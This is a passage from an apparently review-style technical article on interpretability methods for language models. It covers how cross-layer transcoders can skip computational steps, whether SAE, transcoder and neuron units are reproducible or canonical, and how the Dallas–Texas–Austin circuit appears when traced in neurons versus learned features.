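loss = Σ ‖m(ℓ) − m̂(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh( c · ‖W_i‖ · z_i )

The first sum measures reconstruction error across layers, and the second penalises activity across all features. Here z_i is the activation of feature i, W_i is all of that feature's decoder vectors concatenated, and λ and c are constants chosen by the researcher. Tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones.

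Joining the decoders keeps the penalty for additional ones small. If a feature has four decoder vectors of length 1, their joint length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, not 4. In general, N decoders of equal length incur √N times the penalty of one, before the tanh reduces the difference further.

If c · z_i is 1, a feature with one decoder of length 1 has a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76, in units of λ. Adding three more decoders of the same length raises it to tanh(2) = 0.96, whereas four separate features with one decoder each would have a total penalty of 3.05. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by more than two-thirds if one feature writes to all four layers. TopK limits only how many features are active, so the extra decoders don't count towards its limit.

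The reconstruction term doesn't favour the correct steps either, because it depends only on the total written to each layer. Lange and colleagues argue that these two facts together push a CLT towards early features that write the results of later computation directly. The CLT then approximates a deep network with a wide, shallow one.

A shallow approximation usually needs many more features, but this doesn't necessarily increase the penalty, which applies to active features and not to the size of the dictionary. A table of a thousand special cases, only one of which is active at a time, can incur as small a penalty as a single general feature.

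### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

Lange and colleagues tested the argument on a small network they built by hand, so that they would know the right answer. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is either −1 or 1. The expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d.

The network has two MLP layers. The first has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
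- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both XORs are true. The inputs and the five neuron values each have their own direction in the residual stream, so they can't interfere with one another.

There are 16 possible inputs, which fall into four groups of four:

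| a and b | c and d | Number of inputs | Active first-layer neurons | e + f + g + h | Output i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | 4 | e or f, and g or h | 2 | 1 |
| Different | Same | 4 | e or f | 1 | 0 |
| Same | Different | 4 | g or h | 1 | 0 |
| Same | Same | 4 | None | 0 | 0 |

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs, and per-layer transcoders for comparison. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read only e, f, g and h, and its features were active only when the expression was true, so it preserved both steps.

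The CLT had no active features in the second layer. Its eight first-layer features read a, b, c and d and wrote the outputs of both layers. Four corresponded to the four inputs that make the expression true, and the other four each detected a case in which one of the XORs is false. An attribution graph built from this CLT would show the final answer coming directly from the inputs.

The network actually has two steps, according to both of the researchers' tests. If a researcher removes the first layer's output before it reaches the second layer, i is 0 on every input. The final answer also has its own direction, separate from those of e, f, g and h.

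Sparsity alone doesn't fully explain why training produced the shortcut. A CLT could copy the five neurons as features, with learned offsets supplying the average outputs. Three features would be active on each of the four true inputs, one on each of the eight inputs with a single true XOR, and none on the other four, for an average of 1.25. The trained CLT had about two active features per input, so it was less sparse than this faithful solution.

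A sparser shortcut is possible with 12 features, each of which recognises one of the 12 inputs that activate a neuron and writes the right values to both layers. It would average 0.75 active features per input. Per-layer transcoders would need at least one more active feature on each of the four true inputs, which brings the average to 1. The training objective can therefore reward skipping a step, but the shortcut that training found wasn't the sparsest one.

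MLP neurons would make a perfect graph of this network, with four nodes feeding into a fifth. But the researchers gave each neuron a clear meaning when they built the network, so the experiment is no evidence of how readable neurons are in language models.

### Whether a skipped step matters if the output is right

One reader suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than −1 and 1, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues agreed that the test would be interesting but replied that two mechanisms can produce the same output for every input and still differ. For example, repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school give the same answer through different steps.

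The toy network also provides an example of this. Suppose a CLT copies the first layer's four neurons and adds four features of the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each combination of signs. These four features write only to the second layer's output. The CLT then matches the network at both layers for all real inputs between −1 and 1, without using e, f, g or h to compute the answer.

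The difference appears when a researcher changes an intermediate value. With a and c at 1 and b and d at −1, setting e to 0 lowers the network's output from 1 to 0, but the CLT's output stays at 1. Circuit tracers use graphs to predict the effects of this kind of intervention, so the skipped step matters even though the network and the CLT agree on all those inputs.

Another reader asked whether the missing step matters, since one layer is enough to compute the function. Lange and colleagues answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, not just reproduce its answer.

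The more serious limitation they acknowledge is that the network has only 16 inputs. A table with one feature for each combination of 20 binary inputs would need more than a million features, so a CLT for a language model may have to learn some of the intermediate steps. It could still use shortcuts for common or memorised phrases.

Finding a skipped step in a real CLT is harder than in the toy network, partly because of how researchers intervene on cross-layer features. If a feature's contribution to layer 5 causes part of its contribution to layer 7 in the original model, adding both by hand counts the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating all the changed MLP outputs first and holding them fixed up to a chosen layer. This also prevents the layers in that range from responding to one another, so any knock-on effects are visible only beyond the range, and a step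 that the CLT skipped within it won't show up.

### Signs of the same tendency in language models

Nobody knows the correct circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small with 100 million tokens and about 10,000 features per layer. Both averaged roughly 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly too, so joint training alone doesn't explain the difference.

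They then compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using an existing CLT and Google's Gemma Scope transcoders. They report using 60 prompts in the text but 45 in a caption. The prompts were a mix of memorised passages, sentences written for the test and text from the internet. For each graph, they calculated what share of the positive contribution to the top output came from features up to a given layer. With per-layer transcoders, this share rose steadily through the model. With the CLT, nearly all of the positive contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

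Both results fit the theory that CLTs collapse several steps into early features. But a CLT that worked as intended would also move features towards the early layers, because it would represent a concept once, at the layer where it first appears, instead of repeating it in every layer that amplifies it. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut can look identical to a feature that really persists over many layers. The measurements also record the layer where a feature reads, not where it writes, so a feature in layer 1 may contribute mostly to the MLP output of layer 20.

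The size of the effect in Gemma is still hard to explain by merging alone. If the CLT is right, almost everything that matters for the top output can be computed from information available in the first two layers, apart from what attention moves later. That seems unlikely for a 26-layer model, though it is possible for short or memorised prompts.

The perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues are more direct, and they didn't show CLTs to be clearly less faithful than per-layer transcoders. If skipped steps were common and important, CLTs should respond noticeably worse to changes in earlier features. However, the tests used a different model, and averages over many perturbations could hide serious failures in particular circuits.

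*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares CLT features with neurons. It uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier research had identified MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. The Goodfire researchers trained a CLT with 589,824 features and examined the ones that mattered most on this prompt.

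Some of these features also seemed to promote larger numbers, but they often responded less systematically to the starting year than the neurons did. One promoted numbers above 12 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war started in 1790. Another contributed only when the war started in year 11, and a third only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire notes that such narrow features look more like special-case lookups than the neurons do.

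The shortcut theory predicts features like these, but the experiment's design also made them more likely to appear. The researchers selected features on a single prompt that starts in 1711, so features that respond only to 11 had a good chance of being included. Goodfire acknowledges that averaging over many starting years might have produced a cleaner circuit.

### Two explanations for the same word

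The results from per-layer transcoders and CLTs differ most clearly on the MIT licence, a short legal text included with a lot of software. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce "sell". One promotes all forms of the word, such as "selling" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, including "edit", "build" and "install". The graph also has some direct connections from words specific to the licence. Lange and colleagues interpret this as general grammar with a small memorised correction.

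The CLT also has a feature that promotes "sell", and another that is active on the commas in this list. But these features connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or are active nearly everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the sentence.

To check whether the verb features were specific to the licence, the researchers had a language model write 20 texts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the texts with lists and in none of those without. Steering the features with a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". It had a similar effect on an invented licence, with the model switching to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

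These results are good evidence that the verb features have an effect outside the memorised text. They don't establish that the model relies on those features to predict "sell" in the MIT licence, because steering can change an output even if the model could have produced it by another route. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT's graph may be accurate for this prompt and that the extra step may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

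A reader raised the different objection that the CLT may just have missed one feature in the middle of the model. The researchers replied that their theory predicts CLTs will tend to miss such features. But a single example can't show whether the miss reflects that tendency or an ordinary gap in the CLT's dictionary. Using a memorised text makes the cause even harder to identify, because Lange and colleagues had also found that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, for reasons they couldn't explain.

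Researchers who need to know whether a model memorised an answer or worked it out should therefore not rely on a CLT graph alone. When the graph shows a direct path from the prompt to the output, they can trace the prompt again with per-layer transcoders or neurons. If a step appears in the new graph, they can test whether the original model depends on it by ablating the connection between the layers involved.

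### Cross-layer decoders and neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a link between the use of cross-layer decoders and unfaithfulness in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they measured how much it relied on its cross-layer decoders and how closely it matched the nearest MLP neuron. The two were negatively correlated, with coefficients from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. A distinct group of features closely matched single neurons and wrote little to other layers.

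In per-layer transcoders, nearly all the agreement with the MLP's Jacobian came from features that match neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore take the correlation as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections don't follow the original model's computation.

However, some negative correlation is almost unavoidable. A neuron writes only to its own layer's MLP output, so a feature that copies it needs little from the decoders for other layers. A feature that correctly combined neurons from several layers would need those decoders and wouldn't closely match any one neuron. The correlation is therefore consistent with both an unfaithful shortcut and genuine superposition across layers. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test whether features with strong cross-layer decoders predict the effects of changing the layers in between.

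### The price of the extra decoders

The number of decoder matrices in a CLT grows with the square of the model's depth. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, so a CLT for it needs 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 decoder matrices. With 16,384 features per layer, the total is

351 × 16,384 × 2,304 ≈ 13.2 billion decoder parameters,

for a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features need 26 matrices, or about 1 billion parameters. Either design needs roughly another billion for the encoders.

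This is the size of the smaller CLT for Gemma 2 2B listed by *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open library many researchers use to draw attribution graphs. The larger one has 2.5 million features, which would require about 78 billion decoder parameters.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train CLTs for two models in this family on one H100 processor. A CLT for the 2B model, with 2 million features and a billion tokens of training text, would take about 210 hours. One for the 9B model, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, would take 3,844 hours. Splitting a CLT over many processors also creates heavy network traffic, because each processor holds only some of the features and the processors must combine their results at every layer.

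MLP neurons need no training, but their graphs are larger. Keeping the 64 strongest neurons in each layer of a 26-layer model gives 1,664 candidate nodes per token, compared with on the order of a hundred for a CLT. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 per layer for comparisons with learned features. A graph with more active nodes takes more computation because each one needs its own backward pass, although researchers can save time by starting with the most influential nodes.

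A researcher then has to recognise which neurons in different layers do the same job, a task that a CLT partly takes over. Shabalin and Piotrowski are cautiously optimistic that grouping neurons into supernodes can solve this problem. A researcher can also split a supernode back into its neurons to check whether it hides a step, but can't inspect the layers that a CLT feature spans in this way.

### What open tools have changed

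Anthropic published its circuit-tracing work in March 2025 without its training code, and few other groups had the resources to develop their own. Lin reported in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) that by August researchers had released CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and that *circuit-tracer* could draw graphs with them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had also published a training library for people with few processors. *circuit-tracer* now also supports a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI.

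The most complete training library so far is described by Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*. They used it to train a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The run took 17 hours on eight H100 processors and covered 300 million tokens. Two changes account for much of the saving:

- The library compresses the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4, at the price of a 12.5% error in the stored values.
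- Once few enough features are active, it looks up only their decoder vectors instead of multiplying by the whole matrix.

The second change helps CLTs more than per-layer transcoders, because the decoders make up most of a CLT. Even so, Draye and colleagues say that CLTs take a lot of resources to train and analyse.

More efficient training doesn't remove the incentive to skip steps, because Draye and colleagues still train for reconstruction and sparsity. They found that training directly for a high replacement score gave unstable and noisy results. A higher score wouldn't rule out skipped steps either, since shorter paths can raise it.

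Lange and colleagues propose several changes to the design but have not tested any of them systematically. They think the most promising is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that four decoders of length 1 count as 4 instead of 2. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. The tanh may be partly responsible, because in the earlier example the penalty for one feature would rise only from 0.96 to just under 1, while the penalty for four separate features would still be 3.05.

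Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five layers, a CLT for Gemma 2 2B would need at most 130 decoder matrices instead of 351, and no feature could jump from the start of the model to the end. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers, and the graph would need several features for a concept that persists longer. Ameisen and colleagues suggest having all features share one learned linear map from each layer to the next, which would remove the need for separate decoders. Sharing the maps might also make it harder for a feature to write unrelated output to a later layer, though nobody has reported testing that.

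## Whether any unit is canonical

A cross-layer transcoder with a different penalty would give different features for the same language model, and so would a dictionary with a different size or different random starting weights. Two researchers can therefore trace the same prompt and get different nodes because of choices they made before tracing. Canonical units would avoid this problem, but the word can mean several things:

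- The model fixes the units, so the analyst doesn't choose them.
- Training the dictionary again gives the same units.
- The units are indivisible and complete, so none breaks down into simpler ones and none is missing.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses a demanding definition of "canonical", requiring a set of units to be unique, complete and atomic. Researchers have tested learned features mainly by changing the random seed and dictionary size.

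### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, varying only the random seed for their starting weights. Features come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs every feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

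Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained from different random seeds on an MLP in Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

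Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a detection test. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

Overlap depends on the training method. Wider dictionaries reduced it, and longer training increased it. SAEs with ReLU and an ordinary sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google's researchers that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement among them may overstate how reproducible their features are.

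Features that don't recur across seeds may matter less than you would expect from how many there are. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Together, though, they covered small groups of dimensions that did recur across seeds, so they weren't just noise.

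Suppose a model uses four dimensions for some group of related concepts. One SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another might learn (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Both sets span the same four dimensions, but every direction in one has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the other, so the two SAEs would share no features. The four features would then be reproducible as a group, although the individual nodes in a graph would not.

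### Making the dictionary larger

Leask and colleagues tested the effect of size by adding features from a large SAE to a smaller one and checking whether the reconstruction improved, a method they call stitching. They used SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

Adding features from the 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature one tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error when those features were unlike anything in its dictionary. In the larger SAE, 657 features had a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller one, including a feature that responded to "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 on other text to 3.29 on text that activated this feature, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. Error was still falling at 98,304 features,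 so nothing suggests that the largest dictionary was complete either.

Making a dictionary larger can also produce features that combine simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine features can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations over the six simpler features.

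To look for SAE features that are combinations of simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a 49,152-feature SAE. The second SAE expressed each vector as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E", among others. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

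However, the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The rest might include something specific to Einstein that the listed parts don't capture. A readable breakdown also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The experiments support the claim that dictionary size determines how finely an SAE divides concepts more strongly than the claim that any particular feature is a compound. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

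### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Some transcoder features correspond to individual MLP neurons, which are fixed by the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski split the neurons by sign, then compared each feature's encoder with the neurons' effective encoders and its decoder with their output directions. They call a feature a neuron feature if both cosines with the same neuron exceed 0.6, or 0.7 in some analyses. Chance can't explain matches this close, because in Gemma 3 4B a random direction would typically have a cosine of less than 0.1 with even the closest of the 20,480 signed neurons in a layer.

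The table gives the results for Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, which have about 262,000 features per layer. "Activations" means the share of all feature activations that come from neuron features.

| Model | Dictionary, two-thirds through the model (cosine above 0.6) | Activations, same layer | Dictionary, average over second half (cosine above 0.7) | Activations, average over second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
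| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

Neuron features make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary because, on average, they are active over ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size, partly because larger models have more neurons to copy while the transcoders stay the same width. In Gemma 3 27B, there are roughly 97,000 neuron features but only 43,008 signed neurons in the layer, so many neurons must have several copies.

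The 83% figure comes from one layer and the looser threshold. Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features' average share of activations in the second half of the model ranged from 14% to 59%, and was above 50% in seven. Neuron features are usually less common in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share rises from almost none in the first layers to more than half midway through the model.

In attribution graphs from nine transcoders, neuron features made up about 40% to 75% of the nodes in the last third of the layers, and at most a third of the nodes in the first third. In late layers, a graph of transcoder features therefore often shares many units with a graph of neurons.

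Features with weights close to a neuron's generally behave like that neuron too. Shabalin and Piotrowski took features whose decoders closely matched a neuron's and tested whether the neuron's activation predicted when the feature was active. The prediction was almost perfect for features with an encoder similarity of at least 0.85, but only slightly better than guessing for those between 0.3 and 0.5. A feature can therefore write nearly the same output as a neuron while responding to different text.

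### Whether only the copies are reproducible

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with different seeds for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B to see which features recur. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder similarities to it were both above 0.7.

| Features in dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features among them | Activations from recurring features |
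|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 13.7% |

About nine in ten neuron features recurred at every width, and they made up most of the recurring features except in the largest dictionary. A dictionary about 30 times larger had only slightly more than twice as many recurring features. Similarly, in TopK SAEs for the same layer's MLP output, 83% of neuron features recurred, compared with 1.2% of other features.

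JumpReLU transcoders trained with different code showed a very different pattern. With 262,000 features, they had about 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features were not neuron features. Even the TopK transcoders trained with that code had twice as many recurring features as neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they haven't characterised these other recurring features. The claim that only neuron features recur therefore depends on the training method, and most of the open transcoders they studied were trained with JumpReLU.

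Leftover random weights may explain part of the difference. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoders of features that didn't match neurons kept a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions. For neuron features, the median was close to zero. If two counterparts each keep a cosine of 0.6 with unrelated starting directions, their own cosine can't exceed about 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so they would fail the test for recurrence even if training changed them in exactly the same way. But in the JumpReLU run with saved starting weights, most features that were ever active had moved far from those weights.

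The choice of starting weights can also make features match neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions, 92% of the features ended with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% with random starts. Training also reached the same loss faster. Evidently, many different encoder directions allow equally good reconstruction, and the analyst's choice of starting weights partly determines which ones training finds.

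Good scores on standard tests don't show which features belong to the model. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. Tests that compare features with the MLP itself are more informative, although the Jacobian comparison favours neurons and their copies. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features alone matched the whole transcoder's alignment of about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

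Shabalin and Piotrowski also note that most of their results come from per-layer transcoders for dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on mainly English text. They add that the cut-off that best separates neuron features from the rest varies between 0.6 and 0.9. Some features just below it may be sparse combinations of neurons, so it would be wrong to dismiss all the features below the cut-off as training artefacts.

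### When the model has as many neurons as the dictionary has features

Mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons among experts as Gemma 4 26B does, weaken the case for a larger dictionary. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B has 131,584 neurons, or 263,168 after the split by sign. A typical transcoder has 262,144 features, so learning every neuron perfectly would leave essentially none for anything else.

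In practice, when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders for layer 26, only 15.8% of the features were neuron features, and these covered only a quarter of the neurons. Starting the encoders at neuron directions raised the share of neuron features to 30.7% and the share of neurons covered to 44%. The baseline transcoder mostly copied neurons that were often active.

Neurons are hard to copy even for a network of the same form. The researchers trained gated MLPs to imitate one MLP of Gemma 3 4B. A student with the same number of neurons reproduced 72.6% of the original neurons at the 0.7 threshold. With half as many neurons, it reproduced 28.2%, and with an eighth as many, 0.9%. Reconstruction error rose much more gradually, from 2.3% to 15.2%. A narrow student can therefore produce nearly the right output with few of the original neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders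 with an expansion factor below four, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

Neuron graphs may be easier to organise in mixture-of-experts models. In graphs for 23 short prompts in Gemma 4 26B, one expert usually accounted for most of the routed experts' influence in a layer. This would give researchers a natural way to group neurons, but the result is preliminary. In most layers, the routed experts together had less influence than the shared expert, which runs on every token.

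### A model whose units are known

Nobody has a list of the true units of an ordinary language model, so comparing dictionaries can show that they disagree but not which one is right. To get around this, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small five-layer model that writes simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight strongest on each token and sets the rest to zero. Every MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of sum that SAEs and transcoders are supposed to recover.

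Its neurons are also easy to interpret. Descriptions of them predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. For example, one neuron responds to planning verbs and another to loud sounds.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving both the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. They found the learned decoder vector closest to each true output vector, then averaged the cosine similarities across the true vectors. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had lower reconstruction error, 1% versus 3.8%.

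Even under ideal conditions, where the true vectors would have been a valid solution, the SAE learned a different dictionary with low error. An SAE has to account only for the outputs, and many sets of directions can do that well. A transcoder must also predict from the input which vectors will be active, which rules out some of the wrong dictionaries. The transcoder's structure resembled the sparse MLP's, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but it still outperformed the SAE when the researchers changed the number of active features or used other sparsity methods, with three seeds each.

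Even so, an average of 0.709 is only just above Paulo and Belrose's threshold for a shared feature, so the transcoder recovered many of the vectors only roughly. The test also treats the model's neurons as the right answer. It shows that transcoders are better at finding neurons forced to specialise, but not how well they separate concepts that share neurons in an ordinary model.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues compressed the sparse MLP into a dense one with 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many. Each original neuron corresponded mostly to about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 original ones. One dense neuron combined original neurons linked to body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. If ordinary models resemble compressed versions of wider, sparser ones, their neurons can be divided into many simpler units. But the dense MLP learned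 only to imitate the sparse one, and a model trained on text may have less mixed neurons.

### Training the model again

Neurons don't depend on a dictionary, so the corresponding test for them is to retrain the language model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of four others, using activations over 100 million tokens.

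With tens of thousands of candidate neurons, some will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other models, and subtracted the resulting correlation from the original. If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8, and the best matches among the mixed versions average 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, but conceded that no threshold is principled.

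Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or about 1.3%, qualified as universal. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally strongly active, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one thing. Most had clear interpretations. For example, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. The remaining neurons' activations before the nonlinearity usually followed a bell curve, which would fit a mixture of many unrelated influences.

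Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* that ablating universal neurons significantly affected the predictions of five GPT-2 Small models. Most of these neurons also stayed universal between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps, especially in deeper layers.

The 1% to 4% for neurons and the 30% to 42% for SAE features come from different kinds of experiment, so comparing them doesn't show that features are more reproducible. The SAE figures come from retraining the SAE on an unchanged language model and measuring similarities between weights, whereas Gurnee and colleagues compared retrained language models and measured correlations between activations. A fair comparison would train dictionaries on each of the retrained models and apply one measure to both kinds of unit. The neurons Gurnee and colleagues studied were also ungated, so their figures may not carry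 over to the gated MLPs in most recent models.

### How far each unit qualifies

MLP neurons are canonical in the sense that the model's weights determine them. Two researchers studying the same model will always have the same neurons, although they still choose whether to split them by sign and how many to keep. The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, but neurons aren't a complete list of concepts, because many phrases have no neuron of their own. Neurons can also often be divided into smaller units. Most of them would be different in a retrained model, so a neuron circuit describes one particular set of weights.

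SAE and transcoder features fail the strictest definition of a canonical unit, and they depend partly on the analyst's choices. Some features recur when researchers retrain the dictionary. In late layers, many of these are copies of neurons, but the large group of stable features in JumpReLU transcoders could include units that neurons don't provide. These studies don't report how often cross-layer transcoder features recur across seeds. A published dictionary at least lets everyone work with the same features.

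## The same computation traced in different units

If a dictionary's features depend partly on the analyst's choices, it matters whether different units lead to the same explanation. Researchers have traced three computations in both neurons and learned features: recalling a state's capital, adding two numbers and deciding where a line of text should end.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", using cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features that they grouped by hand. In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then both promote "Austin". On this account, the model first identifies the state and then its capital, as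 a person would.

Arora and colleagues studied the same task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using MLP neurons and RelP scores. They wrote 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and had the model continue from "Answer:". They excluded 12 neurons, each in a different layer, that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active, so they seem to carry no information about any one task.

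On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the categories in the CLT graph.

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word in English, the word in several languages, Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word in English, the word in several languages, statehood |
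| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Text about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" (one of the three) |

To test each group, they multiplied the activations of all its neurons by a single number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

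They also scaled a single "say a capital" neuron, L23/N8079−, by factors from 0 to 2. In most of the 50 questions, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state. This result is the best evidence here that the model takes two steps, because it is not obvious why a model that had only memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would answer "Texas" instead.

The match with the CLT graph is less striking than Arora and colleagues suggest. They point out that both the model and the unit were different, but they already knew the six categories and chose 9% of the neurons by reading descriptions. Someone looking for six other groups among the 257 might have filled those too.

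Four of the groups also follow almost directly from the question and its answer, since any model that answers "Austin" to a question containing "Dallas", "capital" and "state" probably has units related to those words. Only the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups go beyond the text, and the Texas group has two neurons. Some of the labels fit loosely. For example, one of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston.

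The steering results are stronger evidence than the labels because they depend on what the neurons do in the original model. But the researchers could choose a different multiplier for each group, which made it easier to change the top answer.

The agreement suggests that the two models answer the question similarly and that either unit can reveal this. But if the neuron graph had lacked a Texas step, nobody could have told whether the cause was the unit or the model, because the two graphs come from different models.

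### Addition

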